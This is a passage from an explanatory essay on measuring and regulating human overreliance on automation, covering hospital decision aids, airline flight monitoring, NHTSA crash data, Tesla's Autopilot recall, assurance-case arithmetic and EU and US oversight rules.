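Re-reading has its own weaknesses. People change some answers for no particular reason, and they may look harder than usual when they know they are in an audit. If years with the aid have weakened a doctor's unaided skill, re-reading will also count errors the doctor would once have caught as errors they could not have noticed.

Comparing sites can reveal differences, but those between wards A and B may come from their patients rather than their doctors. For example, ward B's wrong recommendations may have been tenfold overdoses, which are easy to spot. The hospital could test this by giving doctors from both wards the same 50 recorded cases. If several hospitals plan to introduce an aid, they can start in different, randomly chosen months, so that those still waiting show what would have happened without it.

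Investigators can use near misses to study errors before anyone is hurt. If pharmacists intercept 12 wrong doses in a month that doctors had accepted from the aid, the hospital can look up what each doctor opened before accepting the dose and how long they took. It should not treat the 12 as an error rate, because a rise to 20 the next month could mean that doctors were checking less, that pharmacists were checking more, or that the reporting form was easier to fill in.

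Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos of drivers asleep in moving cars, 17 of them from 2026. The videos are good evidence that some drivers appear to rely on the automation completely, but we can't tell from them either whether this happens once in a thousand trips or once in a million.

### How airlines watch normal flights

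Airlines have audited ordinary work for decades, in two complementary ways. One is flight-data monitoring, in which an airline copies the data its aircraft record on every flight. Software searches the data for events such as a fast approach or a late descent, and analysts look for patterns across many flights. Because the data include the autopilot's modes and the pilots' control inputs, an analyst can pick out flights on which the autopilot failed to level off at the selected altitude and measure how long the pilots took to step in.

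Airlines use line observation to find out whether pilots check the autopilot when nothing goes wrong, which flight data do not show. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and notes errors, including those the crew catch themselves. The observer can see whether one pilot compares a new route with the chart before the other enters it. Pilots probably check more when somebody is watching, so the observations may overstate how much they normally check.

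Flight-data monitoring is useful for an audit mainly because it covers uneventful flights as well as accidents. Suppose the autopilot fails to level off on 20 of 10,000 flights, and the crew correct the error within ten seconds on 18 of them. The airline knows how often the automation failed and what share of the failures pilots caught in time. It can track both figures from year to year without waiting for an accident.

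Both methods also depend on the cooperation of staff. Airlines generally do not discipline pilots for what an observer sees, and they keep pilots' names out of the analysis. A hospital that punished doctors for what its logs showed would give them a reason to open every test result without reading it, and the logs would then show more checking than took place.

Hospitals can collect comparable data. In the German breast-screening study that Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, the software's alerts, the radiologists' responses and the results of later tests were all available. To measure underreliance, the screening programme would have to follow up the 1,156 cases in which radiologists rejected an alert and find out which of the women later developed cancer.

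The programme would also have to follow the women whom the software labelled normal, because when a radiologist agrees with a wrong "normal" label, the log records no disagreement and the cancer may not appear until months or years later. A screening programme could turn this study into a permanent audit by keeping the same records continuously and repeating the count every quarter. It should start a new series of counts whenever the supplier changes the software, since the habits radiologists formed with the old version may not suit the new version's errors.

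### Crashes that the manufacturer never hears about

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has no comparable record of normal driving and relies heavily on crash reports. Since July 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before. These include crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed away, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

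A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. The NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. The cars sent Ford some data, but not whether an airbag had deployed. The car in Philadelphia automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

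Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The database lists data sent automatically by the car as the source for only two of them, and according to the description of one of those two, the driver had reported the crash.

Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85 per cent of the total. The next-highest manufacturer filed 99, and nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Data sent automatically by the cars was the source for 83 per cent of Tesla's reports. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not show the full extent of crashes involving partial automation.

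Based on the NTSB's percentages, Tesla's share of the reports would fall from 85 to about 56 per cent if the database excluded automatic reports and contained only those from other sources, such as complaints and claims. This is a rough estimate, because some crashes that the cars reported would otherwise have come to light in another way. Even the lower figure does not measure how dangerous the cars are, because it does not account for how many there were or how far people drove them with the automation on.

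NHTSA gave similar warnings with the first figures it released. Streetsblog USA (2022) reported that Tesla accounted for 273 crashes in those figures, or 69.6 per cent, and that NHTSA did not know the company's share of cars with such systems or how much their owners drove.

### Why the counts cannot rank systems

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = miles driven with the automation on × crashes per mile × share of crashes that the manufacturer detects.

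Suppose two manufacturers differ in all three.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the automation on | 1,000 million | 100 million |
| Crashes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share that the manufacturer detects | 90% | 10% |
| Reports | 900 | 20 |

Manufacturer A, whose cars report their own crashes, files 45 times as many reports as manufacturer B, although B's cars crash twice as often per mile. A regulator that ranked the two by number of reports would mistakenly investigate A first and penalise it for building cars that report crashes automatically.

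Mileage data would correct part of the error, but only if they are complete. NHTSA reported that crash rates fell by 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* (2019) argued that the fall appeared only because NHTSA had ignored miles that it could not assign to the period before or after installation.

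Missing mileage data can easily create an apparent effect of that size. Suppose cars crash once per million miles both before and after an update. If the data include all 100 crashes from the 100 million miles driven before the update but omit 40 million of those miles, the earlier rate appears to be 1.67 crashes per million miles. The update then appears to have cut the crash rate by 40 per cent, although it had no effect on it.

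An auditor cannot measure reliance from a crash rate alone, even an accurate one. A car may crash more often because its automation fails more often, because its owners use it on harder roads, or because they watch the road less. To separate these causes, an auditor would need to know how often the automation failed and how often the driver caught the failure.

In its 2026 report, the NTSB recommended that new cars with partial automation automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes the manufacturer must report. This would make crash detection more consistent. In 2017 the NTSB had also recommended requiring manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on. It closed that recommendation in 2026, classifying the response as unacceptable, and its new recommendations to NHTSA do not include mileage reporting. If NHTSA adopts them as written, the crash count will be more complete,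 but the public will still be unable to calculate a crash rate from it.

### Whether the Autopilot recall worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them new software, which gave NHTSA a chance to find out whether a change to driver monitoring had worked. The agency had investigated Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention, while the system's capable steering and ease of use encouraged them to trust it.

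| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers who turned the wheel by accident cancelled the steering but not the cruise control, and might not notice | An optional setting that cancels both, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers could use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other traffic controls |
| Drivers stopped attending as soon as they switched Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
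| Drivers stopped attending later | A one-week suspension after repeated failures to respond |
| Alerts were hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

Within months, NHTSA had doubts about the remedy, and it opened a new inquiry on 25 April 2024. Its opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides these crashes into nine collisions with something in the car's path, six losses of control on slippery roads and five cases in which the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering.

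Those 20 crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address. Whether it helped depends on how many times the same cars would have crashed on the same journeys without it. The remedy halved the number of crashes if there would have been 40, but achieved nothing if there would have been 20. The notice does not give the distance the cars had driven.

NHTSA's test of the warnings is stronger evidence. Its engineers covered the driver-monitoring camera in cars with the old and new software and found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that someone could avoid the stricter monitoring by blocking the camera, but the test does not show how the new software performs when the camera has a clear view of the driver.

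The optional setting was more obviously weak because it was off in cars that received the remedy as an update, so the owner had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could also change the setting while driving, and Tesla had altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after introducing it. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The public evidence supports his criticism of the optional setting better than it supports a judgement of the whole recall.

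NHTSA asked Tesla for the data an auditor would want. It requested the miles driven with and without Autopilot in each week after the recall, with the Autopilot miles split between cars that had the new software and cars that didn't. It also asked how many warnings the cars had displayed, and how often each car had suspended its driver's use of Autopilot.

With those figures, the crash comparison would be feasible. If the 2 million cars each covered 5,000 miles a year on Autopilot, together they would drive 350 million miles in about two weeks. That distance would be enough to detect a one-fifth fall from a rate of one crash per million miles. Isolating the effect of the recall would be harder, because Tesla had released other updates at around the same time, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and owners who installed the software late may drive differently from those who installed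 it at once.

Warning counts would be harder to interpret than crash counts. Stricter software gives more warnings for the same behaviour, so a rise could mean that drivers had become less attentive or that the software had become better at detecting inattention. NHTSA would have to test how each software version responds to the same behaviour before comparing their warning counts.

Outsiders cannot make either comparison. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire first response, so no public version exists. The public can see how many cars have the new software, which NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts at 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, or 98.8 per cent. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it does not measure the remedy's effect on drivers.

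NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its Autopilot inquiry by autumn 2026, more than two years after opening it. It has since closed other investigations into Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that one ended in July because NHTSA had seen little demonstrated hazard. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports the closure of another, into a feature that moves a car by remote control, and notes that closing an investigation is not a finding that no defect exists. If NHTSA closed the Autopilot inquiry on similar terms, that would not by itself show that the remedy had worked.

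In September 2026 the congressman who wrote about sleeping drivers asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the camera. NHTSA's engineers had tested Autopilot's warnings with the camera blocked more than two years earlier and found no improvement.

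## Making and judging the case that reliance is under control

The public still cannot tell whether Tesla's Autopilot recall worked. A developer can do better by making an assurance case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An assessor, such as a regulator or a company buying the system, then looks for the weakest step in the argument.

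### The central number

Suppose a carmaker develops a hands-free system for motorways. The automation errs dangerously twice in 10,000 hours, for example by failing to slow for a stationary vehicle. The carmaker's target is at most one accident in 100,000 hours, during which the automation will make about 20 such errors. If every error that a driver misses causes an accident, then

highest acceptable miss rate = target accident rate ÷ rate of dangerous errors = 1 ÷ 20 = 5 per cent.

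A driver who notices the error too late to avoid the accident counts as having missed it. If emergency braking prevented half of the resulting accidents, drivers could miss 10 per cent of errors. But the carmaker would have to show that the braking works when the rest of the automation has just failed.

The 5 per cent also depends on how well the carmaker knows the error rate. If it saw two errors in 10,000 hours of testing, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 per 10,000 hours (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit), and drivers could miss only 1.6 per cent of errors. If it saw 20 errors in 100,000 hours, the upper limit would be 2.9 per 10,000 hours, and drivers could miss 3.4 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask how many hours of testing the error rate is based on.

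### Building the case

The carmaker might claim that on mapped motorways, at up to 65 mph and with a named version of the software, drivers will miss at most 5 per cent of the automation's dangerous errors. The claim has to cover foreseeable misuse, meaning behaviour the manual forbids but the carmaker can expect. The two fatal crashes of Fords using BlueCruise and the tests of Tesla's recall provide several examples.

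| Foreseeable misuse | Measure | Evidence that the measure works |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a screen between short looks at the road | An alert when looks away add up, which ends only after a 2-second look at the road | Records of drivers' gaze over months of ordinary use |
| Looking at a phone held in front of the road | A camera that detects the phone | Tests with phones in many positions, by day and night |
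| Speeding through roadworks | A speed limit that the driver cannot raise | Drives through roadworks with temporary limits |
| Driving when drunk or sleepy | Detection that works while the car is steering, followed by a controlled stop | Simulator tests with impaired drivers |
| Covering the camera | No automation while the camera has no view of the driver | Attempts by testers to defeat it |

Even with all this evidence, the carmaker hasn't shown that drivers catch 95 per cent of errors. In San Antonio, Ford's system gave its alerts as designed and the driver still hit the stationary Honda. The carmaker therefore also needs to run a test in which the automation fails, and count the drivers who respond in time.

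A bowtie diagram can help a developer find forms of misuse it has overlooked. The harmful event goes in the middle, with its causes and the preventive measures on one side, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the other. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to decision aids in hospitals, but leaves testing how well the measures work to future research. An assessor should not accept a diagram of untested measures as evidence that reliance is under control.

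### What a user test can show

Under the rule for planted errors, a limit of 5 per cent requires 59 drivers who each catch one error. The carmaker needs 86 such drivers if it allows for the uncertainty in an error rate based on 100,000 hours.

User tests are often much smaller. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If 15 drivers all caught the error, the true miss rate could still be 18 per cent, which would mean 3.6 accidents in 100,000 hours. If drivers miss 10 per cent of errors, twice the limit, they have a 21 per cent chance of passing a test with 15 drivers but only a 0.2 per cent chance with 59.

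Even a test of 59 drivers shows only how those drivers behaved while being tested. Ordinary drivers may miss more errors, because test drivers may be the carmaker's own engineers, who know how the system fails, or volunteers from the public, who know they are being watched. If ordinary drivers miss three times as many, a 3 per cent miss rate in the test becomes 9 per cent on the road, or 1.8 accidents in 100,000 hours.

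People also behave differently when a system is new to them, as the month-long Autopilot study found. The carmaker should therefore test people who have used the system for months, and test each of them only once so that they don't expect the failure.

The most serious weakness may be that the automation and the driver tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose drivers miss 2 per cent of errors by day and 20 per cent at night, and do a tenth of their driving at night. A test that matches their driving hours gives an average miss rate of 3.8 per cent, which meets the limit. But if half of the automation's dangerous errors happen at night, drivers miss 11 per cent of all its dangerous errors, and there are 2.2 accidents per 100,000 hours instead of the predicted 0.8. The test should therefore weight each condition by the share of the automation's dangerous errors that happen in it.

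An assessor can check for these weaknesses by choosing the drivers from a list of owners and planting a failure the carmaker has not seen. The assessor should also ask for the results of every test the carmaker ran, including any it stopped early.

### When the claim lapses

The carmaker should state in advance which changes would make the claim lapse. These would include a software update that changes the automation or the alerts, permission to use the system on new roads or at higher speeds, and a new group of users. The NTSB considers the gap between what drivers expect of a system and what it can do particularly worrying when drivers don't know the car, as with a rental.

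A fall in the automation's error rate should also prompt a new test, because drivers who see fewer errors may check less.

Accidents can also refute the claim. If the true rate were exactly one accident in 100,000 hours, the chance of four or more in the first 100,000 hours would be only 2 per cent. A cautious carmaker would suspend the system sooner and act on near misses, such as a driver braking at the last moment.

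Confirming the claim on the road takes longer than refuting it. The carmaker would need about 300,000 hours without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the target. It could collect them in a year by first releasing the system in 1,000 cars that each use it for 300 hours. A system that only just met the target would probably fail this check, because it would average three accidents over those hours.

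### What the rules require

Few rules require anything like a case that reliance is under control. A rule can require a measure (such as an alert), a test of the measure or of its users, or an outcome (such as a maximum accident rate).

| Rule or guidance | Measure | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design that lets people oversee the system | No specific test of the people | "Effective" oversight, with no figure |
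| EU distraction-warning rules | A warning when the driver looks away | Of the warning | None for drivers |
| UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance | Monitoring and escalating warnings | Of the car | No maximum miss rate |
| FDA guidance on human factors | Design that reduces errors in use | Of representative users | Acceptable remaining risk, with no fixed error rate |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Information that lets a clinician review the advice | None required | None |
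| Certification of flight-deck design | Predictable equipment that helps crews manage errors | Analysis, simulation or flight tests | Crews can do their tasks safely, with no error rate |
| ISO 21448 | Measures against foreseeable misuse | Verification and validation | Targets that the manufacturer sets |

The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, according to the NTSB. The warnings must work in manual driving as well as with partial automation. Above 50 km/h, the technical rules require a warning once a driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds. The San Antonio driver's last looks at the screen were too short for the rules to require a warning.

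UN Regulation 171 applies to partial automation in the EU and other places that have adopted it. It requires manufacturers to monitor whether drivers are engaged and to guard against overreliance and foreseeable misuse. A car can pass if its warnings come at the right times, even if there is no evidence that drivers catch 95 per cent of its errors.

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard for road vehicles, comes closest to requiring an assurance case. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot handle a situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Manufacturers set criteria for acceptable risk and collect evidence that they have met them. An assessor still has to judge whether the criteria are strict enough, since the manufacturer chose them.

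In its 2016 guidance on human factors for medical devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to observe representative users doing the tasks in which an error could cause serious harm. This test reveals overreliance only if the device gives a wrong output during it. If a decision aid is right throughout, the manufacturer learns whether doctors can use it but not whether they would reject its errors.

Some decision aids avoid these requirements because US law does not class them as medical devices. To qualify, software must, among other things, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Developers have to make this review possible, but they don't have to show that busy clinicians carry it out. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and became more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation.

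Rule 25.1302, in both the US and European standards for large aircraft, requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the equipment. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously and, as far as practicable, help crews manage the errors they can be expected to make. The rules set numerical targets for equipment, such as that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but they set none for crews.

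Manufacturers can still assume in their safety analyses that pilots will respond correctly to a failure. Boeing assumed this when assessing the 737 MAX's flight-control software, before two crashes killed 346 people. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alerts that the underlying sensor fault would set off. The pilots in those crashes did not over-rely on automation, but the assurance case for the hands-free car would have the same flaw if nobody had tested its 5 per cent figure in realistic conditions.

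### The AI Act's duty of awareness

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks when a system is used as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

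Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat it as a duty to include a notice. They argue that it should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because it demands effective oversight. This is the better reading, since a notice that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make oversight effective. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either Ford crash, so a notice about its limits would probably not have helped those drivers much.

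The Act also divides responsibility awkwardly. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the employer controls their workload and training. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. An assurance case for a hospital's decision aid would therefore need both the provider's user tests and the hospital's evidence that doctors have time to check its output.

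Enforcement will be hard, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias and recreating the conditions in an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the records for signs such as decisions made too quickly. They also warn that providers may protect themselves by encouraging people to reject the system's output. An assessor should therefore measure underreliance too.

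Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a similar test in a non-binding guide. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the employer uses it before release and in training. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose and the doctor has to notice and correct it. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a wrong output in live use could cause a real error. The guide sets no pass mark, so an employer could find that doctors miss a third of the errors and still have followed it.

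Article 9 of the Act separately requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand. An assessor could reasonably ask for one of those metrics to be the share of errors that people miss.

None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have separate approval laws.

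Providers also still lack detailed instructions. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance will follow. In December 2025, AESIA expected one standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. But the draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards body CEN, has only "Logging" in its title. The Serbian standards institute's listing, *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (ISS, 2026), shows a separate standard on transparency and human oversight as a new project approved in March 2026.

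### The gap in the United States

The NTSB found in 2026 that the US had no performance requirements for driver monitoring and no federal guidance on designing partial automation. The Department of Transportation has issued four versions of its automated vehicle policy, all about higher levels of automation. A carmaker can therefore sell a hands-free system in the US without showing any regulator that drivers will catch its errors.

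In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown no interest but that NHTSA could write the standards itself. NHTSA presented early research results in November 2025.

The NTSB now recommends that NHTSA require monitoring "capable of minimizing" disengagement, complacency and misuse. That would be a clear improvement, but it would set no limit on how many errors drivers may miss. By contrast, NHTSA's emergency-braking standard sets a result that the car itself must achieve.

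### Whether mandatory oversight makes things worse

Some critics think a duty of human oversight can itself do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight most of them require. The duty then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and the person overseeing it takes the blame when it fails. Green was writing about government decisions, but a carmaker can likewise blame the driver after a crash by pointing out that the manual said to watch the road.

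In its advice on automation bias, AESIA's guide places final responsibility on the people who interact with the system, although elsewhere it also makes the provider's staff responsible. A doctor could then be blamed for a bias that, according to the guide, doctors can be expected to have.

Laux and Ruschemeier find a related loophole in the AI Act. A provider can decide for itself that some systems are not high-risk, for example because they only support a human decision, and Article 14 then doesn't apply. But automation bias is most likely to matter when a system supports a human decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove high-risk status. That should narrow the loophole, but the exception remains in the Act.

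The best reply is to make the developer prove that people can oversee the automation. Abolishing the duty to oversee it would remove the stop button and the authority to override, even though people catch many of automation's errors. Green himself proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. If 12 of 59 drivers miss the planted error, the carmaker should restrict or redesign the automation instead of reminding drivers to pay attention.

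An assurance case can also make it harder for a carmaker to shift the blame to drivers. If the carmaker claims that drivers miss 5 per cent of dangerous errors, and its case therefore predicts one miss in every 100,000 hours, it can't call that miss unforeseeable. If drivers actually miss 30 per cent, there will be six accidents in that time instead of one, and the carmaker should answer for its false claim. A driver who was drunk, as in Philadelphia, would still be at fault for being drunk.

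Courts can also look beyond a person's formal role. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a ruling on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a computer's output, even if a person has the power to decide otherwise.

This reply works only where someone can establish that an output was wrong. A tester can plant a tenfold overdose or a stationary car, but not an error in a decision where experts disagree about the right answer. For such decisions, a developer cannot show that human oversight works, and Green's objection remains unanswered.
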